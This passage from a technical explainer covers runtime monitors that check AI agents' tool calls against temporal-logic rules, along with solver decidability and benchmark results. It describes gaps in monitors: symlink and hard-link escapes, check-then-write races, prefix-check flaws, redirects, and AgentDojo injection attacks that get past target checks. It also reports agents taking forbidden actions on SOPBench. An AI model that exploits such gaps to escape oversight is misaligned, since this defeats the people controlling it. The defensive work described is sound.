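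Python's function for real_σ is `realpath`, but its default setting is risky here because the result may still contain links. If it reaches a missing file, a loop of links or a directory it has no permission to read, it appends the rest of the path unchanged. The strict setting raises an error in all these cases, including missing files, so it would block every write that creates a file. The `ALLOW_MISSING` setting, available since version 3.14, suits a rule about writes because it accepts missing files and raises all other errors.

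NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) states that the reference Filesystem server could also allow access to unintended files through symbolic links within allowed directories. This flaw has the same affected versions and recommended upgrades as the prefix flaw, but replacing the string prefix check with a component prefix check would not have fixed it.

Resolving symbolic links does not detect hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and the file system treats both names the same way, so `realpath` has no symbolic link to resolve. If a payroll file also has a name in `/srv/reports`, writing to it under that name satisfies the rule.

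### What the trace must record

If there are no links, the paths in the example trace are enough. Otherwise the monitor has to record what the file system looked like, just as Kamath and colleagues record a tool's state before each call. It doesn't need a copy of the whole file system. For each write it can store the resolved path r next to the path p that the agent wrote, and for each confirmation the resolved directory s next to d. The rule then compares the resolved versions:

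```
G ∀p ∀r ( write(p, r) → ∃d ∃s ( O confirmed(d, s) ∧ inside(r, s) ) )
```

Here `inside` again applies the plain component test to two recorded values, so anyone who checks the trace a month later gets the same answer. If they resolved p and d again, the result would depend on the links that exist then. The stored strings are also the part of the rule that a solver for string operations can handle.

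The monitor should resolve d when the user confirms it and store the result as s. Suppose the user confirms `/srv/reports`, and somebody later replaces it with a link to `/srv/payroll`. If the monitor resolves d again at the next write, both d and the path being written lead into `/srv/payroll`, and the rule accepts the call. If the monitor uses the stored value s = `/srv/reports`, the rule rejects the call. However, if somebody renames the directory for a good reason, the agent has to ask for confirmation again.

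The set of confirmed directories can also change during a session. An MCP client, the program that connects an agent to a server, can send the server a list of directories called roots. According to *Filesystem MCP Server*, the reference server's manual, a new list completely replaces the directories allowed so far. The operator O ("once") would still accept a directory from an old list. If `new_list` holds whenever the client sends a list, and `listed(d)` holds when that list contains d, the following condition selects only the current directories:

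```
(¬new_list) S listed(d)
```

The Model Context Protocol specification describes roots as guidance and does not make servers stay within them. *Roots* marks the feature as deprecated from protocol version 2026-07-28 and directs developers to pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration. For the directory rule, a tool parameter is a poor substitute for a confirmation because the agent writes it, so the trace still needs a separate event in which the user approves the directory.

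The rule must also cover every call and every argument that contains a path. *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a server for Git repositories that a deployer could restrict to one repository when starting it. Versions before 2025.12.17 did not check whether the paths in later tool calls were within that repository. In the directory rule, the operator G ("always") requires a path check at every write, but only for tools the deployer has mapped to `write`. A tool that moves files has two path arguments, and both need checking.

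Some calls name only one directory but affect many files. Eve (2026), an automated security researcher, reported in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* that one server's search tool checked the directory where a search started but not the entries it reached, so it could follow a link out of the allowed area. Eve also found that the reference Filesystem server checks each entry again. A monitor that reads only the call's arguments cannot check those entries, so the tool must either check each one itself or submit each file access to the monitor as a separate event.

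### Between the check and the write

A check is valid only at the moment it runs. The monitor resolves p, finds that it is inside d and allows the call. The tool then opens p by name, and the operating system follows the links again. If another process has replaced a directory with a link in the meantime, the tool opens a different file from the one the monitor approved. Model Context Protocol calls the link check in `safe_join` "point-in-time" for this reason. The agent can cause the problem itself if it sends two calls at once and one of them rearranges directories. Running the calls one after another, with a new check before each, prevents that case but doesn't stop other processes from changing directories between the check and the call.

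Miggo found such a gap in the Filesystem server's writing functions. The patched server creates a new file only if nothing, not even a link, already has that name. To change an existing file, it writes a temporary file and then renames it over the old one in a single operation, which replaces a link instead of following it. These measures protect the last name in the path, but if a directory earlier in the path is a link, the system can still follow it. Model Context Protocol suggests opening files with the `O_NOFOLLOW` option in directories that other processes may change, but on Linux this option also protects only the last name.

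To close the gap, checking and opening have to be a single operation. Neil describes `os.Root`, added in Go 1.24, which does this. The program opens the directory once and then asks for files by names relative to it. The library follows links and ".." but blocks any that lead outside the directory. On Unix, the program holds a reference to the directory itself, so it keeps using the same directory even if somebody renames it.

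`os.Root` does not prevent access through mount points, which attach another part of the file system at a directory, because creating a mount point requires administrator rights. It can also take much longer to open paths with many names. It depends on system calls that Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript, does not offer, so Go programs that rely on Node.js for file access remain exposed to the gap. The reference Filesystem server is a Node.js program, which may be why its patch uses exclusive creation and renaming instead.

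It makes sense to split the directory rule between the monitor and the tool. The monitor checks whether the user has confirmed a suitable directory, then passes the tool that directory and a relative name. The tool opens the file in a way that can't leave the directory. If the tool can't do this, it can return the resolved path of the file it opened, and the monitor can compare that path with r. This comes too late to prevent the write, but the monitor can stop the agent before its next call.

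### Addresses and hosts

Rules about e-mail recipients and web addresses need a similar relation. A domain name is a list of labels separated by dots, with the broadest label last, so the comparison must start from the right. A host `h` is under an approved domain `a` if the list of labels in `h` ends with all the labels of `a`, in the same order. For example, `mail.example.com` is under `example.com`, but `notexample.com` is not, although its string ends in `example.com`. Domain names are case-insensitive, so both should be in lower case before the comparison. Names with letters outside the English alphabet should be in the ASCII form that the Domain Name System (DNS) uses.

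For an e-mail recipient, the monitor first separates the address from any display name and then takes the part after the last "@". It has to do this for every recipient, including those who only receive a copy. Requiring this part to equal the approved domain is usually safer than accepting everything under it, because a different organisation may run a subdomain:

```
G ∀r ( send_to(r) → ∃a ( O approved_domain(a) ∧ domain(r) = a ) )
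```

For a URL, the monitor should extract the host with the same parser that the fetching tool uses. A URL can have a user name before the host and a port number after it, so searching the string for the host can easily return the wrong part. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24052* records that Claude Code checked for trusted domains with `startsWith()` before version 1.0.111. A host such as `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` would pass that test, although the owner of `example.com` controls it. If an approval covers only part of a site, such as `https://example.com/docs`, the rule has to match the scheme, host and port, and then compare the names in the path from left to right.

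Redirects have much the same effect as symbolic links. An approved host can redirect the tool to another host, so the tool should either refuse redirects or submit each new address to the monitor before fetching it. E-mail is harder to control because a mailbox in the approved domain may forward its messages elsewhere, and the forwarding doesn't appear in the agent's trace.

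## What a solver can decide about arithmetic and strings

Once the monitor has recorded the totals, discounts and resolved paths, each rule becomes a formula about a single moment, with no temporal operators. If an argument is still unknown, a solver has to find a value that satisfies the formula or prove that none exists. Whether it can always do so depends on the operations in the formula. It can for subtraction and path containment, but not for products of two unknown integers or for some common string functions.

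The table covers formulas without quantifiers, built from atoms with "and", "or" and "not". The complexity column gives the worst case as formulas grow. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is both in NP and NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it runs. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory.

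| Theory | Decidable? | Complexity | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationals: addition, comparison, multiplication by constants | Yes | NP-complete; polynomial time without "or" and "not" | A fee is at most 2.5% of the transfer |
| Integers: the same operations | Yes | NP-complete | The payment in cents equals the total minus the discount |
| Integers with products of variables | No | – | The discount is rate × total, rounded to a cent, with both unknown |
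| Reals with products of variables | Yes | NP-hard, in PSPACE | The same rule without rounding |
| 64-bit integers or doubles | Yes | NP-complete | Amounts arrive as doubles |
| Word equations: joining strings, equality, prefix | Yes | NP-hard, in PSPACE | The path begins with the confirmed directory and a slash |
| Word equations and regular expressions | Yes | PSPACE-complete | The path also has no ".." among its names |
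| Word equations and length | Open in October 2026 | – | A passage copied from a document is at most half as long as the document |
| Word equations and replace-all | No | – | The path lies in the directory once every backslash is a slash |
| Word equations, length and string-to-number conversion | No | – | The amount is part of a longer string |
| Straight-line string formulas | Yes | In EXPSPACE | The backslash rule again, written as a sequence of definitions |

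### Linear and nonlinear arithmetic

Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement of linear integer arithmetic, even with quantifiers. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974, without relying on an unproved assumption, that any such algorithm needs at least doubly exponential time on some formulas. The invoice rule requires that some total t and some discount d exist, but both must come from recorded calls, so a program can avoid this running time by replacing the quantifiers with a list of cases. For example, two readings and two approvals give four equations joined by "or".

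Arithmetic conditions are harder to decide over whole numbers than over fractions. If the agent has to pay an invoice of 10,001 cents in two equal instalments of a cents, the condition is 2a = 10,001. A typical integer solver first finds the fractional solution, a = 5,000.5, and then splits the problem into two cases, a ≤ 5,000 and a ≥ 5,001. Neither case has a solution, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". In a larger problem each case may need further splits, and their number can grow exponentially.

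The rounding condition for a 15% discount was linear because its rate was a constant. With the rate r, in whole per cent, as another argument, the condition becomes nonlinear:

```
r·t − 50 < 100·d ≤ r·t + 50
```

This is a problem only while r and t are both unknown. If the agent has already read a total of 19,999, the product is 19,999·r, which is linear. For a discount of 3,000, the solver then finds r = 15. If the company grants only 5%, 10% or 15%, the author can write the condition once for each rate and join the three versions with "or".

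If a formula can contain any number of products of unknown integers, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether it has a solution. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in integers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists in 1970, building on results by Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, as *Quadratic Equations in Graph Products of Groups and the Exponent of Periodicity* (2026) recounts. His result implies that for every computer program there is a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program halts. A method for the equations would therefore also determine which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A rule language that allows sums and products of two variables can express all these equations, because any polynomial can be built from those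 operations one step at a time.

The problem is still semi-decidable, because a program that tries all combinations of integers in turn will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there isn't, the program runs forever. Undecidability is also a property of the whole class of formulas, and a particular formula may be easy to decide. In practice, amounts also have limits. If no total exceeds a billion cents and the rate is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there are finitely many combinations, so the question is decidable.

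Over the real numbers, statements with products remain decidable. Alfred Tarski published an algorithm in 1948 that decides any statement about real addition, multiplication and order. The reals are easier than the integers, although they are the larger set, because a polynomial in one real variable changes sign only a finite number of times, so an algorithm can cut the number line at those points and test one value in each piece. With several variables, it eliminates them one after another in a similar way.

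A real solution isn't necessarily a possible amount, since r·r = 2 has a real solution but no integer or rational one. Negative answers do carry over, because if no real numbers satisfy a formula, no integers do either. For example, a solver can prove over the reals that a discount of at most 15% never exceeds a fifth of the total:

```
0 ≤ r ≤ 15  ∧  t ≥ 0  ∧  100·d ≤ r·t  ∧  5·d > t        unsatisfiable
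```

Such a formula must exclude rounding, because requiring d to be a whole number of cents reintroduces integers, and combining integers with products makes the theory undecidable.

Formulas over doubles and 64-bit integers are decidable because each variable has a finite number of possible values. The solver replaces every operation with a logical circuit and searches for bits that make the formula true. These circuits are large, since multiplying two doubles requires multiplying two 53-bit numbers, which takes 2,809 one-bit products before any addition. But they reproduce the computer's rounding exactly. With t = 199.99 and d = 100.00, the formula a = t − d ∧ a = 99.99 is satisfiable over the rationals and unsatisfiable over doubles. The query therefore has to use the same number type as the checker, or the solver can return a payment that the checker refuses.

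### The invoice rule as a query

After positions 0 and 1 of the trace, the total is 24,000 and the discount 3,600, and the only unknown is the payment. In SMT-LIB's notation, which puts each operator before its arguments, the query is:

```
(declare-const a Int)
(assert (= (+ a 3600) 24000))
(check-sat)
(get-value (a))
```

The solver returns "sat", short for satisfiable, and the value 20400. A second query adds the line `(assert (not (= a 20400)))` to check whether any other amount satisfies the rule. The solver returns "unsat", so 20,400 is the only payment that does. Under the rule with a two-cent tolerance, the second query would be satisfiable, for example by 20,398.

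The discount can be the unknown instead. Say the agent wants to pay 20,000 before anybody has approved a discount, and company policy limits discounts to 15%:

```
(declare-const d Int)
(assert (= (+ 20000 d) 24000))
(assert (<= (* 100 d) (* 15 24000)))
(check-sat)
```

The first condition forces d to be 4,000 and the second allows at most 3,600, so the answer is "unsat". The agent has no reason to ask a manager for approval, because no permitted discount would make this payment correct.

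If the invoice number is also unknown, the solver can treat the total as an uninterpreted function of it, so that the same invoice always has the same total. Linear arithmetic remains decidable with such functions. The theories of linear arithmetic and uninterpreted functions share only equality, so a solver can run a separate procedure for each and pass equalities between them, as Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen described in 1979. Strings and integers are harder to combine because length and number conversion connect them more closely.

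### Word equations and regular expressions

A word equation sets two strings equal, each made by joining fixed text and variables. With "+" for joining, the main part of the directory rule is a word equation with one extra variable z for the rest of the path:

```
p = d + "/" + z
```

Suffix and substring tests work the same way. For example, the gift-card test of Kamath and colleagues amounts to payment = x + "gift_card" + y.

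Gennady Makanin proved in 1977 that word equations are decidable, and Wojciech Plandowski later showed that polynomial memory is enough to decide them. Andrey Markov had hoped to use word equations to solve Hilbert's tenth problem, according to *The Satisfiability of Extended Word Equations* (2018). He translated them into polynomial equations, so a proof that word equations are undecidable would have settled Hilbert's problem.

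A solution may be very long, and a program that tries longer and longer strings never stops if there is none. Nielsen's transformation avoids this problem for quadratic equations, in which each variable occurs at most twice. Take the equation X + "a" = "b" + X. If X is empty, the equation becomes "a" = "b", which is false. Otherwise X begins with "b", so we can write X as "b" + X′ and cancel the first "b" on both sides. This gives X′ + "a" = "b" + X′, which is the original equation with the variable renamed. Every case either fails or returns to the start, so the equation has no solution. A step never makes a quadratic equation longer, so only finitely many equations can arise and the search always ends.

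The equation p = d + "/" + z is simpler still, since each variable occurs once. *Quadratic Word Equations with a Linear Side* (2026) proves that deciding whether a quadratic equation has a solution is NP-complete if at least one side has no repeated variable. In that case, whenever Nielsen's method can turn one equation into another, it can do so in at most polynomially many steps, so every solvable equation has a solution reachable in that many steps.

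A regular expression describes a set of strings by a pattern. Klaus Schulz extended the decidability of word equations to equations whose variables must also match such patterns, as *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025) notes. The directory rule needs this extension because a prefix test is only correct for paths without "." and "..". In the following patterns, `[^/]` stands for any character except a slash, `*` for any number of repetitions and `+` for at least one:

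```
name    :=  [^/.][^/]*  |  \.[^/.][^/]*  |  \.\.[^/]+
normal  :=  (/name)+
```

A name may start with an ordinary character, a dot followed by an ordinary character, or two dots followed by at least one more character. This excludes only the empty name, "." and "..". Patterns raise the complexity to PSPACE-complete, because determining whether any string matches every regular expression in a list is already PSPACE-complete.

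Some formats, such as JSON, need a context-free grammar rather than a regular expression, because opening and closing brackets must match at any depth. Two context-free conditions on a single variable already make the problem undecidable, because no algorithm can always tell whether two context-free grammars share a string. *Visibly Pushdown Languages in Groups* (2026) states that word equations remain undecidable with a narrower class of conditions, in which each symbol by itself shows whether a nested part opens or closes, as brackets do. It's better to check the JSON with an ordinary parser and use the solver only for the values inside.

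Forbidding a substring can be harder than requiring one. A regular expression can express the rule that an outgoing message must not contain a known password. If both strings are unknown, the condition covers every position where the password might start, and a word equation with one extra variable cannot express it. *Negated String Containment is Decidable* (2025) gives a decision procedure for such conditions.

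### Length

A fixed length limit, such as "at most 255 characters", needs no new theory because a regular expression can express it. A solver can also decide comparisons between the lengths of unknown strings if regular expressions are the only other constraints on those strings, because linear arithmetic can describe the possible lengths of strings that match a regular expression.

In October 2026, Ciobanu, Gray and Levine still called the decidability of word equations with linear conditions on length "a major open question" (*The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups*).

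Word equations combined with lengths can express that one unknown number divides another, which linear arithmetic cannot. For example, let x be any number of a's followed by one b, and require x + y = y + x. The equation holds only if y consists of copies of x, so the length of y must be a multiple of the length of x. This limited form of multiplication isn't enough to prove undecidability, because Leonard Lipshitz showed in 1978 that quantifier-free formulas with addition and divisibility are decidable. Nobody has yet found a way to express full multiplication with word equations and lengths, or proved that it can't be done. Matiyasevich translated these problems into polynomial equations in 1968, so a proof that they are undecidable would also be a new solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, as Ciobanu and colleagues point out.

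The question affects systems that supervise agents. Anand and colleagues write their argument constraints over strings and linear integer arithmetic, so a constraint that connects the two through length could belong to the open class. Limiting the length of every string avoids the problem. *The Power of Regular Constraint Propagation* (2025) describes two solvers, Kaluza and HAMPI, that set such a limit and translate the strings into fixed-width bit vectors. An "unsatisfiable" answer then means only that no solution exists within the limit. A limit of 4,096 bytes excludes no usable Linux paths, because the system refuses longer ones.

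### Replace-all and number conversion

The function replace-all changes every occurrence of one text into another. A rule's author might use it to turn the backslashes in a Windows path into slashes. Together with word equations it makes satisfiability undecidable, and a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946 explains why. The puzzle consists of numbered pairs of strings, for example (a, ab) as pair 1 and (ba, a) as pair 2. The task is to find a sequence of pair numbers for which the first strings, joined in that order, give the same text as the second strings. Here the sequence 1, 2 works, because both sides give "aba". Post proved that no algorithm can tell for every set of pairs whether a solution exists. Replace-all can state the puzzle directly, with x as an unknown string of one or more digits, each 1 or 2:

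```
y = replace_all(replace_all(x, "1", "a"),  "2", "ba")
y = replace_all(replace_all(x, "1", "ab"), "2", "a")
```

A solver that always answered such formulas correctly would solve Post's puzzle, so there cannot be one.

Conversion between strings and numbers seems harmless, and a rule needs it when a payment tool takes its amount as text. Combined with word equations and length, it is undecidable as well, because it can be used to multiply. Writing n zeros after a number multiplies it by 10ⁿ, so a formula can use terms such as z·10ⁿ. For n ≥ 1, the following conditions have a solution in non-negative integers z and w only if m = n²:

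```
z·10ⁿ − z = 10ᵐ − 1
z − n = w·10ⁿ − w
m < 10ⁿ − 1
```

With n = 3, the first line requires 999·z to be a number made up of m nines, so m must be a multiple of 3 and z is 1, 1001, 1001001 and so on, with m/3 ones. The third line ensures that z has fewer than 999 ones, so dividing z by 999 leaves the number of ones as the remainder. The second line requires this remainder to be 3, so z has three ones and m = 9. Products follow from squares because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². The formulas can therefore express every polynomial equation, and Matiyasevich's theorem applies.

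An amount in its own field doesn't need string conversion in the formula, because the solver can find the integer 20,400 and an ordinary program can write it as text afterwards. If the conversion stays in the formula, SMT-LIB's version returns −1 for any string that isn't made up entirely of digits. The condition "the amount is at most 2,500" then accepts the text "all of it", so the rule should also require digits.

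### The straight-line fragment

A solver can decide many useful string formulas because they are structured like a short program without loops. In this straight-line fragment, each line defines a new variable from earlier ones, by joining them or applying a fixed replacement, and no variable is defined twice. The formula may also require any variable to match a regular expression. Post's correspondence problem falls outside the fragment because it defines y twice.

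In this example, u is a file name that the agent has yet to supply, possibly with backslashes:

```
q := replace_all(u, "\", "/")
p := "/srv/reports/" + q
p must match normal
q must end in ".csv"
```

The solver can work backwards from the last definition. Since p already begins with `/srv/reports/`, it matches `normal` only if q is one or more valid names separated by slashes. The solver combines this with the condition on the ending and then undoes the replacement, so that u may have a backslash wherever q has a slash. This leaves a regular expression for u, and the solver checks whether any string matches it. `july.csv` does, so the formula is satisfiable.

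When a definition joins two unknown strings, the solver also has to consider where the first string ends within the pattern. A regular expression corresponds to a machine with finitely many states, so the solver can treat each state the machine might be in at that point as a separate case, with one pattern for the first string and one for the second. Repeating this over many definitions can take exponential memory, which explains the EXPSPACE bound. *The Power of Regular Constraint Propagation* gives a PSPACE bound for formulas of sufficiently limited structure. It also reports that the fragment stays decidable with conditions on length, on how often a letter occurs and on strings being different.

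When length conditions are used, the replacement text must be fixed. If it could vary, length conditions could express polynomial equations, because replacing every "a" in a string of m a's with a string of n a's gives a string of length m·n.

In *Chain-Free String Constraints*, Abdulla, Atig and colleagues combine word equations, length constraints and transducers, which are finite machines that read one string and write another, as in a fixed replacement. This combination is undecidable in general, but they prove decidability for a class that includes the straight-line formulas and some others.

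### The directory rule as a query

With `/srv/reports` as the confirmed directory and an unknown path that must end in ".csv", the query is:

```
(declare-const p String)
(assert (str.prefixof "/srv/reports/" p))
(assert (str.suffixof ".csv" p))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "sat". The shortest solution is `/srv/reports/.csv`, a file with nothing before the extension, but `/srv/reports/../payroll/july.csv` also satisfies the query. Adding the pattern `normal` excludes the second path. If the query also requires p to begin with `/srv/payroll/`, the solver returns "unsat", because the sixth character of p would have to be both "r" and "p".

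The same kind of query exposes the prefix flaw in the reference Filesystem server. It asks for a path that the faulty test accepts and the corrected one refuses:

```
(assert (str.prefixof "/srv/reports" p))
(assert (not (= p "/srv/reports")))
(assert (not (str.prefixof "/srv/reports/" p)))
```

This is satisfiable, for example by `/srv/reports-old`.

At position 5 of the trace, the path `/srv/payroll/july.csv` is known, and the missing value is a directory d that would permit the write. Under the corrected test, d can be `/srv/payroll`, `/srv`, the file's own path or the empty string, which the pattern `normal` excludes. A solver won't necessarily return the narrowest directory. If it returns `/srv` and the user confirms that choice when the agent asks, the user grants access to far more than one folder. The query should therefore require the longest d that is shorter than the path.

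### How well solvers do

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, allows 20 minutes for each problem. Z3-Noodler, a version of Z3 that handles strings with finite-state machines, won the 2024 strings division (SMT-COMP, *QF_Strings (Single Query Track)*, 2024). It solved 32,195 of 32,659 problems (98.6%), averaging less than one second of processor time per solved problem. Another solver, cvc5, solved 30,457 (93.3%) and averaged 27 seconds.

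Solvers also handle linear arithmetic well. In SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality_LinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), which covers quantifier-free formulas that combine linear arithmetic with theories of equality, SMTInterpol solved 1,798 of 1,936 problems and cvc5 solved 1,795. The part of that division that most closely matches the invoice rule is linear integer arithmetic with uninterpreted functions. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), SMTInterpol solved 286 of 300 such problems, Yices2 solved 283 and cvc5 solved 281.

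Solvers do much worse on nonlinear arithmetic. The best solver, cvc5, solved 6,722 of 10,232 problems (66%) in SMT-COMP's *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), and only 712 of those answers were "satisfiable". These problems also contain quantifiers, so products are not the only reason for the lower score. But quantifiers alone need not lower scores this much. In SMT-COMP's *FP (Single Query Track)* (2025), whose floating-point problems may also contain quantifiers, Bitwuzla solved 1,263 of 1,334 problems and cvc5 solved 1,245.

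Competition problems tend to be much harder than a query about one payment or one path. *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* (2026) describes a database that combines details of the benchmark problems with the results of all past competitions, so readers can look up small problems. One such problem, a suffix test with three unknowns, is about the size of the directory query. According to SMT-LIB, cvc5 and Z3-Noodler answered it in under 0.3 seconds in 2024, and OSTRICH, a solver built around the backward method for straight-line formulas, took about three seconds.

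On harder problems, the choice of solver can matter more than the size of the formula. In SMT-LIB's records for the 2025 competition, OSTRICH ran for about one second on a single but deeply nested regular expression, while cvc5 ran for 300 seconds. On another problem from that year, cvc5, Z3 and Z3-Noodler found a solution in three to four seconds, while OSTRICH returned "unknown" after 20 minutes. SMT-LIB also lists a problem that required one string to match 25 patterns, on which only three of the six solvers gave an answer and cvc5 ran out of time.

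Replace-all is hard for solvers in practice as well as in theory. One 2025 problem uses it six times in a file of only 1,615 bytes, and SMT-LIB lists a definite answer from just one of the six solvers. If a rule needs replace-all only to clean up a path, and the path is already known, the monitor can do the replacement itself before it builds the query.

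## Checking a rule when every argument is known

When the monitor knows every value in a rule, it evaluates each atom pointwise to true or false and uses a finite automaton to track the order of events. Most of the remaining work is finding the right earlier values, because a rule may let the agent rely on any of a thousand recorded totals or confirmed directories.

### From atoms to an automaton

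The refund contract of Xiao and colleagues requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and caps each refund at 42 dollars. For every call, a monitor can compute whether the call is an approval, whether it is a refund and whether its amount is at most 42. An automaton with three states does the rest:

| Current state | Approval | Refund of at most 42 | Refund above 42 | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
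| Waiting | Approved | Failed | Failed | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Failed | Approved |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A session that ends in the state "Waiting" also breaks the contract, because the approval never came. Refunds of 50 and 5,000 dollars lead to the same state, so the automaton does not need a separate state for each amount.

Every LTLf formula has such an automaton, but it can be far larger than the formula. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, avoids building the full automaton. It stores the part of the contract that still has to hold and simplifies that part after each call. At the start, this includes "no refund until an approval". An unrelated call leaves this condition unchanged, an approval makes it true and removes it, and a refund makes it false, so ContrAgent blocks the call. The time per call therefore depends on the contract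 and its atoms, not on the length of the trace. However, ContrAgent can detect a violation late. If a contract requires a receipt at some point and also forbids all receipts, no continuation can satisfy it, but the remaining formula doesn't simplify to "false".

ContrAgent also keeps counters outside the automaton and passes in only whether each count is within its limit. Otherwise, an automaton that allowed at most 10,000 transfers would need a separate state for each number of transfers so far. When ContrAgent refuses a call, it undoes the call's effect on the counters, so refused calls don't count toward the limit.

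If a tool's result breaks a contract, ContrAgent can withhold it from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

### What one stored value loses

ContrAgent's numeric predicates compare a single quantity with a constant. The quantity can be an argument, the length of a text, the number of calls to a tool, the tokens used so far or the time since an event. Another predicate tests whether an argument equals a stored value. None of these predicates subtracts one stored value from another, as the invoice rule requires. But ContrAgent's definition of a predicate allows any deterministic function of the current call and the session's state, so a deployer could add one that computes t − d, and the temporal part would work as before.

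ContrAgent has a predicate that tests whether a tool's file paths lie within a given set. Whoever writes the contract supplies that set with it, so checking paths against a directory that the user confirms during the session would again need a new predicate.

These new predicates would have to read earlier values from the session's context, which holds one value under each key. In this trace, the agent reads a second invoice before it pays the first:

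| Position | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_invoice(id = "INV-7")` | total = 24000 |
| 1 | `request_discount(id = "INV-7")` | approved = 3600 |
| 2 | `read_invoice(id = "INV-8")` | total = 9000 |
| 3 | `pay(id = "INV-7", amount = 20400)` | none yet |

If the context has a single key called `total`, that key holds 9,000 at position 3. The predicate then computes 5,400, so it rejects the correct payment and would accept 5,400 for INV-7. A separate key for each invoice fixes this, but the author can't list the invoice numbers in advance, so the predicate has to build the key from the call's arguments. Each key then holds the latest total for its invoice, which the corrected invoice rule uses. That rule also accepts a discount only if the manager granted it on the latest total, so the monitor has to store each discount with the total it was granted on.

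For directories, the monitor has to keep a set of values, even with a well-chosen key. Suppose the user confirms `/srv/reports` and then `/srv/invoices`. If the monitor keeps only the second, the agent can no longer write its reports. If it stores their parent directory, `/srv`, the agent can also write to `/srv/payroll`, which the user didn't confirm. A single value is enough only if the rule depends on something like the latest value, the largest, the smallest or the sum.

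### ContrAgent's results and latency

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, many of which have numeric thresholds. They ran 40 tasks in each of seven areas with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any rules, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but avoided the forbidden action in only 32% of the others. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. They were 64% and 94% with the procedures in the prompt, and 24% and 98% with a second language model judging each call.

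They also replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. ContrAgent caught 75.1% of the 5,435 unsafe runs, and for every model, at least 74% of the violations it caught involved a value or a threshold. When they replaced the most influential predicate's result with the true answer, the share of unsafe runs caught rose only to 75.4%. Most of the misses therefore came from requirements that no contract covered, and few came from wrong evaluations.

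ContrAgent replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 models. Its contracts refuse a call with side effects if the call's target appeared in a tool's output, was never mentioned by the user and is not among the task's legitimate targets. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and would have blocked 0.8% of the harmless tasks. The test searches for the target's text or domain, so it finds an attacker's address inside a longer string but misses one that the model has rewritten. ContrAgent took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, an advantage that a deployer would not have.

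The checks took well under a millisecond at the median on a laptop with an Apple M4 Pro chip:

| Test | Contracts | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One artificial contract | 1 | 0.005 ms | 0.012 ms |
| R-Judge, per record | 7 | 0.040 ms | 0.141 ms |
| SOPBench, per call | 38–65 | 0.097 ms | 0.272 ms |
| AgentDojo, per call | 8–14 | 0.162 ms | 0.933 ms |
| τ²-bench, per call | 43 | 0.592 ms | 1.380 ms |

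The number of contracts accounts for only part of the difference. At the median, a SOPBench contract took about 2 microseconds to check and an AgentDojo contract took 12 to 20. The AgentDojo contracts are probably slower because their atoms search through everything the tools have returned, which can take longer than evaluating the temporal logic.

A SOPBench task took a median of 1.96 seconds without rules, and ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds. About 1,400 checks could run in that added time, far more than a task is likely to need, so most of it probably comes from additional model turns after a refusal.

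### Tables of earlier values

A rule that may use any earlier value needs a different kind of monitor. MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL, keeps the values in tables, which logicians call relations. It searches for violations, so it drops the outer G ("always") and "for all" and negates the rest of the rule. For the first version of the invoice rule, this gives:

```
pay(i, a) ∧ ¬∃t ∃d ( O read(i, t) ∧ O approved(i, d) ∧ a = t − d )
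```

MonPoly evaluates the innermost parts of this rule first. At the payment in the original trace, the tables for `O read` and `O approved` each have one row, (INV-7, 24000) and (INV-7, 3600) respectively. A join combines rows that match on their shared column, the invoice number, and produces (INV-7, 24000, 3600). The equation adds a column containing 20400. Removing the columns for t and d leaves (INV-7, 20400), the only payment the rule permits. MonPoly then subtracts the permitted payments from the proposed ones and reports any that remain.

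*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) shows how to update the tables from one position to the next, so the monitor doesn't have to reread the whole trace. For φ **S** ψ ("since"), the monitor deletes the rows for which φ is false at the new position and adds those for which ψ is true there. If the operator has a time limit, the monitor also stores each row's age and deletes rows that are too old.

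For example, the monitor keeps a table for the condition `latest(i, t)` from the corrected invoice rule. When the agent reads INV-7 for the second time, the monitor replaces (INV-7, 24000) with (INV-7, 21000), so the table never has more than one row per invoice. The table for `O read` would keep both rows.

Basin and colleagues also proved that the total number of rows is at most polynomial in the number of distinct values in the trace, as long as only a limited number of positions can share a timestamp. Reading the same invoice a hundred times with the same total therefore does not raise the bound. The polynomial's degree is the number of columns in the widest table, so a thousand distinct values in three columns could still produce a billion rows. The proof covers a logic without arithmetic terms, but evaluating a = t − d adds a column and no rows.

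### Equations generate values and inequalities filter them

Every table must be finite, so the monitor has to treat a = t − d and a ≤ t differently. In a row with t = 24,000 and d = 3,600, the equation gives a = 20,400, which the monitor can write into a new column. The inequality a ≤ 24,000 holds for infinitely many integers, so the monitor can use it only to filter rows that already contain a value for a.

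This affects how an author has to write the rule. Suppose a payment may be anything up to some total that the agent has read. The following version fails because the part in brackets describes an infinite set of payments:

```
pay(i, a) ∧ ¬∃t ( O read(i, t) ∧ a ≤ t )
```

Repeating `pay(i, a)` inside the brackets gives a its value first, and the inequality then only has to filter:

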